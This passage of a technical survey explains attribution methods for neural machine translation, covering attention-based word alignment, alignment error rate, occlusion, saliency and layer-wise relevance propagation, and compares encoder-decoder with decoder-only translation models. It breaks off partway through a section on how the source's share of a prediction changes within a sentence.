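# Attribution methods for encoder-decoder translation models and their transfer to decoder-only language models

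## How translation models use the source sentence and what attribution measures

Neural machine translation is translation by a neural network that writes its output one piece at a time. At every step, the network can draw on the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written, called the target prefix. An attribution method scores how much each piece of this input contributed to a given output, such as the next word. The scores help researchers tell whether a word came from the source or the network was mostly continuing its own sentence. Reading the translation is often not enough to tell, because a fluent sentence may have little to do with its source.

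Researchers developed the main attribution methods for translation on encoder-decoder models, in which one network processes the source sentence and a second uses the first's output to generate the translation. The large language models (LLMs) that now dominate translation competitions are mostly decoder-only models, in which one network processes the prompt and output as a single left-to-right sequence. Attribution methods trace information through a model's internal connections, so it helps to know where those connections run in each design.

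### One sentence through an encoder-decoder model

Take the German sentence "Der Hund bellt.", which means "The dog barks." The model has written "The dog" and now has to pick the next word. (The example is convenient because "barks" is a good guess on two separate grounds: it translates "bellt", and barking is what dogs do.)

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. In the notation of Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, the source is a sequence of tokens $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_J)$ and the translation a sequence $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. A special end-of-sentence token closes the source and also stands at position zero of the translation, so that the first real word has something to follow. The model assigns the whole translation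 the probability

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{y}_{<t}$ is the target prefix. The factor for "barks" depends on "The dog" and on "Der Hund bellt."

Both networks are Transformers, that is, stacks of similar layers. In each encoder layer, self-attention lets the vector of every source token take in information from all the others. The layer does this with several heads in parallel. For token $i$, head $h$ computes

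$$\boldsymbol{z}_i^h = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, \mathbf{W}_V^h \boldsymbol{x}_j .$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ are positive and sum to one over $j$; the head gets them by comparing a "query" vector made from token $i$ with a "key" vector made from each token $j$. $\mathbf{W}_V^h$ is a learned matrix. What token $j$ passes on is therefore a weight times a vector, and not the weight alone. A second matrix $\mathbf{W}_O^h$ brings each head's result back to full width, and the layer then computes

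$$\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_{h} \mathbf{W}_O^h \boldsymbol{z}_i^h + \boldsymbol{b}_O + \boldsymbol{x}_i\Big).$$

The last term, $\boldsymbol{x}_i$, is the residual connection, which adds the token's old vector, unchanged, to the attention output, and $\boldsymbol{b}_O$ is a constant vector learned in training. LN stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the vector so that its components have a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The next step is a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and has its own residual connection. Attribution methods for Transformers focus mostly on attention because only attention moves information between positions.

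The encoder outputs one vector $\boldsymbol{e}_j$ per source token. The vector for "bellt" may also encode that its subject is a dog.

A decoder layer also starts with self-attention, but over the target prefix, with a mask that prevents each position from attending to later ones. At the position where the model predicts "barks", this block can use the start token, "The" and "dog". Its output is $\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s$. The next block, cross-attention, runs the same computation, except that the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

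$$\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{h} \mathbf{W}_O^h \alpha_{t,j}^h \mathbf{W}_V^h \boldsymbol{e}_j + \boldsymbol{b}_O + \widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s\Big)$$

In this equation, the sum over $j$ adds information from the German source sentence, and the residual term $\widetilde{\boldsymbol{y}}_t^s$ adds information from the English prefix. This separation is exact in the first decoder layer. From the second layer up, the residual term also carries source information that lower layers have mixed in, so a single layer is not enough to determine the model's overall reliance on the source.

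A feed-forward block completes the layer. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token $w$ a score, the logit $\ell_w$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities: $P(w) = e^{\ell_w} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$. If "barks" is selected, the model appends it to the prefix and repeats the process to predict the full stop.

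### The same sentence as a prompt

A decoder-only model has no encoder or cross-attention. Its input is a single string, which might contain an instruction to translate from German to English, a few sample translations, and then "Der Hund bellt." The model adds its output to the end of that string. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) used five sample translations per prompt, so the test sentence came after five other source sentences and their translations.

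If the prompt fills the first $k-1$ positions of a sequence $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the probability of the translation is

$$P(s_k, \dots, s_N \mid s_{<k}) = \prod_{n=k}^{N} P(s_n \mid s_{<n}).$$

For "barks", $s_{<n}$ contains the instruction, any samples, "Der Hund bellt." and "The dog". Both models thus condition on the source and the target prefix, but they do so through different attention modules. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder-decoder design as having three attention modules, one for each kind of dependency, while the decoder-only design has a single module for all of them.

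| Information moving | Encoder-decoder model | Decoder-only model |
|---|---|---|
| among source tokens | encoder self-attention, in both directions | self-attention, from earlier to later tokens |
| among target tokens | decoder self-attention, from earlier to later tokens | the same self-attention |
| from source to target | cross-attention | the same self-attention |

The first row affects how a model can handle ambiguous words. In German, "Der" can begin a masculine subject or a feminine dative phrase, and only the next word shows which. An encoder can use "Hund" to resolve this ambiguity in the vector for "Der". In an ordinary decoder-only model, the mask blocks information from later words, so the ambiguity can only be resolved at a later position. This restriction seems to hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues let a decoder-only model attend in both directions over its input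 during finetuning, its results improved significantly.

The last row matters more for attribution because no component of a decoder-only model marks where the source ends and the translation begins, so the researcher has to specify that boundary by hand.

A smaller difference is in how the models normalise. The equations above normalise after adding the residual, whereas the decoder-only models of Zhang and colleagues normalise before each block and use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without first subtracting its mean. A method that decomposes a layer term by term therefore needs different algebra for each arrangement.

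### Attribution and its three families

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input token contributed to a specified output. The output must be specified because it could be the probability of "barks", its logit, or the vector from which the model computes the logit. Suppose a method assigns 0.45 to "bellt", 0.15 to "Hund" and 0.10 to the other source tokens combined, with 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for the rest of the prefix. The source contribution, meaning the source tokens' share of the total, is then 0.70. This share makes sense only if the scores are non-negative and measure source and prefix on the same scale, which many methods do not guarantee.

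Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as one nudges each token's input vector. A raw gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input, so Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $\boldsymbol{x}'$ to the input $\boldsymbol{x}$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\boldsymbol{x}' + a(\boldsymbol{x}-\boldsymbol{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da .$$

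Here $F$ is the output in question and $i$ indexes the components of the input vectors. The scores add up to $F(\boldsymbol{x}) - F(\boldsymbol{x}')$, but some can be negative, and all depend on the choice of baseline. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes the technique as well established for other networks but hard to apply directly to language models, chiefly because of their size. In translation, Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers had extended gradient methods to the target prefix without measuring the relative contributions of source and prefix.

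Perturbation methods remove or alter a token and record how the output changes. If deleting "bellt" lowers the probability of "barks" from 0.9 to 0.6, "bellt" scores 0.3. These scores are easy to understand, but they can be misleading when two tokens carry the same information. If either "bellt" or "dog" is enough to produce "barks", deleting only one changes the probability little, so both look unimportant. SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, addresses this by averaging a token's effect over all combinations of the other tokens. Palikhe and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of tokens. The example has eight input tokens (five in the source, including the full stop and end token, and three in the prefix), which give 256 combinations. Forty tokens give about a trillion, so in practice researchers use a sample of the combinations.

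Decomposition methods split an internal vector, or the output score itself, into parts that belong to individual input tokens, and follow those parts from layer to layer. The attention equations above are already sums with one term per token, so the main difficulty is handling the operations around the sum. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers and keeps its total constant. ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, measures each token's contribution to the next layer's vectors and multiplies these contributions across the layers. Both produce shares that can be added up over the source and over the prefix, so they became the main tools for measuring how much a translation model relies on its source.

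### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. For example, a heat map that puts nearly all the weight for "barks" on "bellt" would look right to any German speaker. But if the model still writes "The dog barks" when "bellt" is replaced with "schläft" (sleeps), then the word "dog" was enough to produce the prediction, and the heat map was not faithful. A map with most of its weight on "dog" would have been more faithful, even though it would have looked wrong.

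This distinction affects how to read much of the older evidence. Researchers tested attention, gradient and deletion methods by comparing their scores with human word alignments, which record the source word that each target word translates. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a faithful explanation need not resemble a human alignment, and that an explanation resembling one need not be faithful. Alignments also cover only source words, so they cannot be used to check whether the 0.20 for "dog" was correct.

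Palikhe and colleagues argue that the gap between convincing and faithful explanations widens in language models because of their size and complexity. This is a reasonable expectation, but they don't present measurements of it.

### Where each architecture stands in translation

The best public record of the translation systems people build is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them from participants. They report that all but one external submission used an LLM. That is probably a slight overstatement, since their list includes three systems that use only an encoder-decoder model. Two of these have under a billion parameters and their builders trained them from scratch, while the third adapts NLLB, Meta's model for 200 languages.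 Other teams combined an encoder-decoder model with an LLM. For comparison, the organisers added 20 LLMs, three online translation services and one encoder-decoder model, NLLB.

The 2026 entries continue in the same direction. Many titles in the conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, mention LLM ensembles or "agentic" systems, in which LLMs plan, translate and check in several steps. One entry still translates with dictionaries and hand-written rules. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method, in which an LLM writes a series of candidate translations, prompted each time to refine, and LLM judges then compare the candidates in pairs and vote. Cost has also become a problem, and WMT (2026) runs a separate task on compressing LLMs until they are practical for translation.

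None of this shows that the encoder-decoder design translates worse, because its only representative is often NLLB, which is old and small. At WMT25, the version with 3.3 billion parameters was ranked against commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall. NLLB's best placing there was between eighth and tenth, in English to Bhojpuri, a language with little training data. *FiRE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark, found NLLB weaker than the five other systems it tested when translating into Chinese, but it used the NLLB version with 1.3 billion parameters, and one of the five was an LLM with 72 billion.

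Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more even comparison by training encoder-decoder and decoder-only models from scratch on the same corpus, at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining and were far better at tasks before any further training. After instruction tuning, the difference largely disappeared on a set of tasks that included translation between English and German or Chinese, and the encoder-decoder models took considerably less computing power to run. They attribute the field's move to decoder-only models to the success of the GPT series rather than to a failing of the older design.

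Meta continues to build both encoder-decoder and decoder-only translation models. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoder-only family for more than 1,600 languages and an encoder-decoder model that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. Its models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or exceed a 70-billion-parameter LLM at translation, which is evidence for specialised training more than for either architecture. The encoder-decoder model's encoder is derived from Llama 3, a decoder-only LLM, and its decoder accesses the source through cross-attention.

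## Attention weights and word alignment

Cross-attention weights cost nothing extra to obtain and look like an attribution, so researchers first tried to explain translations by reading them directly.

### Attention as soft alignment

The idea comes from statistical machine translation, the approach that neural networks replaced. A phrase-based statistical system builds its output from pairs of source and target phrases, so it also records which source phrase produced each part of the output. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, notes that this record can serve as an explanation of the translation. Neural models don't produce such a record, and attention seemed to provide a substitute.

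Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to solve a different problem. Earlier encoders squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector, and long sentences suffered. The new decoder was a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a state forward, and it computed a fresh summary $c_i$ of the source for each target word:

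$$c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j).$$

$h_j$ is the encoder's vector for source word $j$, $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state before it writes word $i$, and $a$ is a small network trained jointly with the rest of the model. Bahdanau and colleagues called $a$ an alignment model and treated $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ translates source word $j$. As evidence, they plotted the weights for four English sentences and their French translations, with three of the sentences chosen at random. In one plot, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the weights followed the reversed word order.

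In another plot, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme" and gave weight to both "the" and "man" when producing "l'". This is sensible, because the form of the French article depends on the noun. But "l'" doesn't translate "man", so the weight on "man" can't be the probability of a translation link.

### Word alignment and its error rate

Four plots can't settle how often attention matches a human alignment, so later studies measured it. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, define the alignment of a source sentence of $J$ words with a translation of $I$ words as a set of links

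$$A \subseteq \{(j,i) : j = 1,\dots,J;\; i = 1,\dots,I\}.$$

A word may have several links or none. Human annotators mark a link as "sure" if it is unambiguous and "possible" if it is ambiguous. Let $S$ be the set of sure links and $P$ the set of all links marked either way, so that $P$ contains $S$. The alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, is then

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

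An annotator aligning "Der Hund bellt." with "The dog is barking." might mark four sure links (Der–The, Hund–dog, bellt–barking and the two full stops) and one possible link, bellt–is, since German has no separate word for "is" here. To get links from attention, researchers usually pick the source word with the highest weight for each target word. Suppose this gives the four sure links but also links "is" to the German full stop. Then $|A| = 5$ and $|S| = 4$, and the same four predicted links are in both $S$ and $P$, so AER is $1 - (4+4)/(5+4) \approx 0.11$. AER would be zero if "is" were linked to "bellt" or left unlinked. But picking the highest weight links every target word to something, so words without a counterpart tend to add errors.

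Most papers report AER as a percentage, and many use the same test set of 508 hand-aligned German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The usual baselines are GIZA++ and fast-align, statistical tools that learn from which words tend to occur together in translated sentence pairs. Both can use the complete translation, whereas a translation model at each step can use only the part of the translation that precedes the current word.

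### Early checks on recurrent models

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared attention with word alignments from fast-align, counting how often the source word with the most attention was the aligned one. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% in German to English, where attention was off by one position throughout a sample sentence. The German–English system still translated well. They had no intuitive explanation for the shift and called the result an outlier, although they had seen similar divergence with other training data. Because fast-align is also automatic, these figures measure agreement between two automatic methods.

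*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention weights with human alignments in two German–English recurrent models, one of which also fed the result of each attention step into the next. That model had an alignment error rate (AER) of 37%, compared with 60% for the simpler model and 31% for GIZA++. It also translated better, which might suggest that closer alignment improves translation.

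The results for different parts of speech suggest the opposite. On average, 54% of the attention fell on the aligned source words, with 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles, but the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Ghader and Monz conclude that verbs need context from elsewhere in the source, since much of the remaining attention for verbs fell on adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects. This is plausible, but 14% of that remaining attention fell on punctuation, which is harder to explain as useful context. They also didn't measure how much the target prefix helped, and a verb may be easy to predict because the English subject is already in the prefix.

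### Attention in Transformers

Alignment quality depends heavily on which of a Transformer's heads and layers the attention weights come from. Garg and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer of a six-layer German–English model. The alignment error rate (AER) was 90% or more in the three lowest layers, 41.2% in the fourth, 32.6% in the fifth and 56.3% in the sixth. The fifth, second-to-last layer was also the best for Romanian–English and English–French.

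Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, got worse results from their own six-layer model. Its best layer had an AER of 54.0%, slightly worse than the 53.0% from linking words by how strongly they co-occur in the training corpus, without any translation model. They then trained a separate matrix to predict links from the translation model's internal vectors, using fast-align's output as labels. For Chinese–English, this predictor's AER fell from 54.5% with a one-layer model to 38.9% with a six-layer one, while translation quality rose. The labels were the same each time, so the deeper model's vectors must have held more information about alignment, much of which doesn't show in the attention weights.

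Part of the problem is timing. When the model predicts "barks", the decoder's latest input is "dog", and attention in the lower layers may still be matching "dog" with "Hund". In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) report an AER of 47.7% on the German–English test set when they match attention to the word about to be predicted, and 29.8% when they match it to the latest input word. They list an AER of 20.9% for *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which also uses the second method. But they reject this method as a way to explain predictions, because it shows how the model represents a word it has been given and reveals little about why it chose the next one.

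*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) raises a more general objection. The model computes its attention weights before it selects a word. After "The dog", the weights are the same whether the next word is "barks" or "sleeps", although the two words would have different links to the source. Attention at that step therefore can't provide the separate attribution that each word needs.

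### Occlusion, saliency and supervised alignment

Occlusion is a perturbation method, and it avoids this objection because it starts from the probability of a particular word. Li and colleagues replaced the vector of one source word with zeros and measured the drop:

$$R(y_t, x_j) = P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}) - P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}_{(j,0)}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{(j,0)}$ is the source with word $j$ zeroed out. The target word is then linked to the source word with the largest $R$. Zeros may seem an arbitrary replacement, but averaging over 50 random substitute words gave almost the same AER in Chinese–English (41.7% against 41.8%). In German–English, occlusion had an AER of 42.8%, well below attention's 54.0% but above fast-align's 26.6%.

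These tests use forced decoding, in which the model must follow a human translation and researchers score every word, including words the model would not have chosen. Li and colleagues therefore also hand-aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. Occlusion did much better on these than under forced decoding, with an AER of 20.4%, and beat fast-align, which had an AER of 25.2%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that forced decoding makes a model's alignments look worse than they are.

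Saliency uses gradients instead. Ding and colleagues multiplied the gradient of the target word's probability by the source word's vector:

$$\psi(x_j, y_t) = \frac{\partial P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x})}{\partial \boldsymbol{x}_j} \cdot \boldsymbol{x}_j .$$

On a Transformer this was much worse than attention, with an AER of 77.7% against 53.4%. Averaging the scores over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad, lowered the AER to 36.4%. Applying the same smoothing to attention didn't help (55.8%), so noise alone doesn't explain the gain. They chose the noise level using 30 sentences from the test set, which slightly favours their German–English result, but the other language pairs also improved.

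The score can be negative. In one sentence, the German word "nur" (only) strongly reduced the probability of "should". Since "should" doesn't translate "nur", an aligner should ignore the word, but an attribution should report it because it changed the prediction.

Garg and colleagues took a different approach and trained attention to align. They picked one head in the layer before last and added a second training objective that pushed its weights towards a given set of links:

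$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

AER fell from 32.6% to 25.4% when the links came from the model's own averaged attention. It fell to 20.2% when the head could use the whole target sentence, including words after the one being aligned, and to 16.0% when the links came from GIZA++ instead. GIZA++ itself had an AER of 18.9% on the same word fragments.

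The table lists the German–English results. Merging the alignments from both translation directions usually lowers AER, and Garg and colleagues appear to report merged results, since their baselines match the merged baselines reported elsewhere. Each group also trained its own models, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Study | AER, one direction (%) | AER, directions merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
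| Attention, top layer | Ding and colleagues | 53.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention, best layer | Li and colleagues | 54.0 | – |
| Attention, layer before last | Garg and colleagues | – | 32.6 |
| Occlusion | Li and colleagues | 42.8 | – |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | Ding and colleagues | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| Supervised head, model's own links | Garg and colleagues | – | 20.2 |
| Supervised head, GIZA++ links | Garg and colleagues | – | 16.0 |
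| GIZA++ (whole words) | Ding and colleagues | 21.0 | 21.4 |

The supervised head has the lowest error but is the least useful for explaining predictions, because it can use the word it is supposed to explain and it learned its links from an outside tool. Its low AER therefore doesn't show how the model translates. The supervision is still useful for tasks that need good alignments, since adding it to a larger model left translation quality practically unchanged. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) identifies carrying labels from a text to its translation as a major use of word alignment.

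In the same larger model, alignment quality and translation quality also diverged during training. For English to German, the AER of its attention before supervision was lowest, at 42.7%, after only five passes through the data, and had risen to 66.5% in the finished model.

### Why alignment and attribution differ

A sentence from the European Parliament illustrates the difference. The German "Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht" has the English reference translation "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report." No German word corresponds to "by", but anyone who knows English could easily guess it after "begin".

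Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured where the model got "by" from. They added a little random noise to the source vectors, left the prefix alone, and recorded how much the word's probability varied over $N$ noisy copies $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^n$:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}^n) - \bar{P}\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average probability. They then did the same with noise in the prefix. "By" depended mainly on the prefix, and gradients pointed to "begin" as the most influential word there. The correct attribution for "by" is therefore mostly "begin", but a word alignment can only link it to a German word or to nothing.

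The word "for" is less clear-cut because an annotator would probably link it to "für", but the model's prediction of it also depended heavily on "thanking". An attribution that split the credit equally between "für" and "thanking" could be entirely faithful, yet AER would ignore the half given to "thanking".

Li and colleagues applied occlusion to both the source and the target prefix, then grouped target words by which side contained the single most influential word. About 30% were prefix-driven. In German–English, occlusion's alignment error rate (AER) was 33.9% for source-driven words and 65.2% for prefix-driven ones. Part of this gap arises because prefix-driven words are harder to align, since the error of fast-align, which doesn't depend on the translation model, also rose from 22.6% to 38.5%. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", translated from Chinese, occluding only source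 words linked "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator". When prefix words were also occluded, "is" had the strongest influence on "a".

Alignment still has some diagnostic value for words that the source determines. In Chinese–English forced decoding, the model's top choice for these source-driven words differed from the reference 35% of the time when occlusion gave the right link and 54% when it gave a wrong one. For prefix-driven words, the figures were 33% and 44%. This doesn't prove that wrong links cause bad translations, because some words may be hard both to align and to translate. But AER is a poor test of attribution methods, and Ding and colleagues themselves advise against it because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clearer right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

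### Whether attention can explain predictions

Outside translation, a related dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) by Jain and Wallace. They studied recurrent models for tasks such as text classification and found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient and deletion scores. For many inputs, they could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible, and that weights altered separately for each input don't belong to any model that training would produce. They trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. On some of the datasets, uniform weights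 worked about as well as learned ones, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains predictions.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention in translation models is informative even where it fails as alignment. Many of its errors link a word, such as "by", to the source's end-of-sentence token or final full stop. These tokens contribute almost nothing to the decoder, so a high weight on them means the model is using less of the source. On this view, the wrong link is a sign that the prefix determined the prediction. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on these tokens, the alignment error rate (AER) fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, which means the remaining weights often pointed to the right source word. Also weighting the heads by importance lowered AER to 38.5%.

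The second half of their title, "largely explain model predictions", claims more for attention weights than this evidence supports. They compare the size of the cross-attention output with the source's measured influence in only one example sentence. For the full test set, they show only which parts of speech tend to attend to the closing tokens. Their argument also depends on knowing that those tokens contribute little, and the weights alone aren't enough to establish this.

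## Measuring the source's share with layer-wise relevance propagation

Attention weights can't measure the source contribution, because the cross-attention weights over the source and the decoder's self-attention weights over the prefix each sum to one, regardless of how much the source and prefix contribute.

In 2018, Ma, Li and Koehn gave a translation model a second decoder that couldn't see the source, and measured the source's influence as the difference between the two decoders' predictions. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) objected that the second decoder may reach the same prediction without the source even when the main decoder used it. They instead adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to express the source's contribution to a prediction as a percentage.

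### The first use of LRP in translation

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. At each step back towards the input, it divides the score of each neuron among the neurons that fed it. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to a recurrent Chinese–English model. They divided each neuron's score in proportion to what each input had added to it:

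$$w_{u\to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'},$$

where $u$ is the value of an input neuron and $W_{u,v}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $v$.

Ding and colleagues used the scores to examine individual mistranslations. In one, the model wrote "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". The words most relevant to the second "history" were the Chinese words for "Americans" and "history" and the English "the" just before it, so the prefix contributed to the repetition. In another, the model dropped the Chinese negation "bu" and reversed the meaning of the sentence, although both attention and relevance ranked "bu" highest at that point. They suggest that the English words "will talk" dominated the prediction. This is possible, but the top-ranked word had no visible effect on the translation, which raises some doubt about the scores.

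The 2017 study didn't normalise its scores or calculate a total for the source, and its rule is poorly suited to calculating one. Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs worth 3, 1 and −1. The total is 3, so the rule gives them weights of 1, 0.33 and −0.33. These sum to one, but they make little sense as shares, because one input would have supplied 100% of the result and another a further 33%.

### Dividing relevance within a layer

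Voita and colleagues chose a version of LRP in which every score is positive or zero. Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be neuron $i$ in layer $l$, $R_i^{(l)}$ its relevance and $f(x)$ the output score. All versions of LRP aim at the conservation principle, which keeps the total relevance the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f(x) \quad \text{for every layer } l .$$

To achieve this, each neuron $j$ sends all of its relevance down to the layer below in portions $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, and each neuron $i$ adds up the portions it receives:

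$$R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} .$$

The alpha-beta rule sets the size of each portion. Let $z_{ij} = x_i^{(l)} w_{ij}$ be what neuron $i$ adds to neuron $j$. The rule separates positive from negative contributions. $z_{ij}^+$ is $z_{ij}$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, $z_j^+$ is the sum of all positive contributions to $j$, and $z_{ij}^-$ and $z_j^-$ are the negative counterparts. Then

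$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j^{(l+1)}\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right), \qquad \alpha+\beta = 1 .$$

The fraction after $\alpha$ is an input's share of the positive contributions to the neuron, and the fraction after $\beta$ is its share of the negative ones. Dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one, so no portion is negative as long as neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ is. Voita and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which ignores negative contributions. For the inputs 3, 1 and −1, the positive contributions add up to 4, and the shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

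| Rule | Input 3 | Input 1 | Input −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ratio of Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = \beta = ½$ | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Neurons usually also add a constant, the bias, and the full rule includes its positive part in $z_j^+$. With a bias of 1, the three inputs would get 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the remaining 0.2 would not go to any input. The token scores then add up to less than the total, so they need rescaling to sum to 1.

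### Softmax and layer normalisation

The alpha-beta rule needs a sum with one term per input. A softmax doesn't have this form, because each attention weight depends on all the attention scores at once. Voita and colleagues therefore replace such a function $f$ with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation built from the gradient. For $n$ inputs and a reference point $\hat{x}$, each input's term is

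$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(\hat{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(l)}\big)\,\big(x_i^{(l)} - \hat{x}_i\big),$$

and the alpha-beta rule then divides the relevance in proportion to these terms. They use zero for $\hat{x}$.

In a softmax over two attention scores, 1 and 0, the score of 1 gets a weight of $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$. This weight would be 0.5 if both scores were zero, and its gradient with respect to the score of 1 is about 0.197. Each score's term is half of that 0.5 plus the score times the weight's gradient with respect to it. The terms are $0.25 + 0.197 = 0.447$ for the score of 1 and 0.25 for the score of 0, so the rule passes 64% of the weight's relevance to the score of 1 and 36% to the score of 0.

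The two terms add up to 0.697, not 0.731, because the expansion is only approximate. The shares still sum to one because the rule divides the terms by their total. The gap is much larger for layer normalisation, to which Voita and colleagues apply the same expansion. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the gradient terms cancel and the expansion adds up to little more than the learned offset. The rule still scales the positive terms up to the full relevance. Conservation therefore follows from how the method divides relevance and is not evidence that it does so correctly. Later versions of LRP for large language models treat both operations differently.

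Residual connections cause no such trouble. They are plain additions, for which the expansion is exact.

### From the decoder to the encoder

An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers, so Voita and colleagues propagate relevance in two stages. The first stage starts from the logit of the model's top-ranked token and works down through the decoder. Every decoder layer receives the encoder's output through cross-attention, so each one passes some relevance to the encoder. The relevance that reaches the bottom of the decoder belongs to the target prefix. The second stage propagates the encoder's relevance down to the source tokens. A token's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to the components of its input vector.

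Suppose a model with two decoder layers is about to write "barks" after "The dog", and the total relevance is 1. If 0.35 leaks out at the upper layer and 0.25 at the lower one, 0.40 is left for "The" and "dog", and the encoder distributes 0.60 over "Der Hund bellt." (These numbers are invented.) No relevance has another way out, so at every step $t$

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} R_t(y_j) = 1 .$$

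The sum over the prefix excludes the start token, so the source contribution to the first word is 100% by definition. Voita and colleagues therefore begin their plots at the second word.

### How the source's share changes within a sentence

Voita and colleagues trained standard six-layer Transformers on random subsets of the WMT14 English–French data, from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged each result over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. The patterns were the same for sentences of other lengths.

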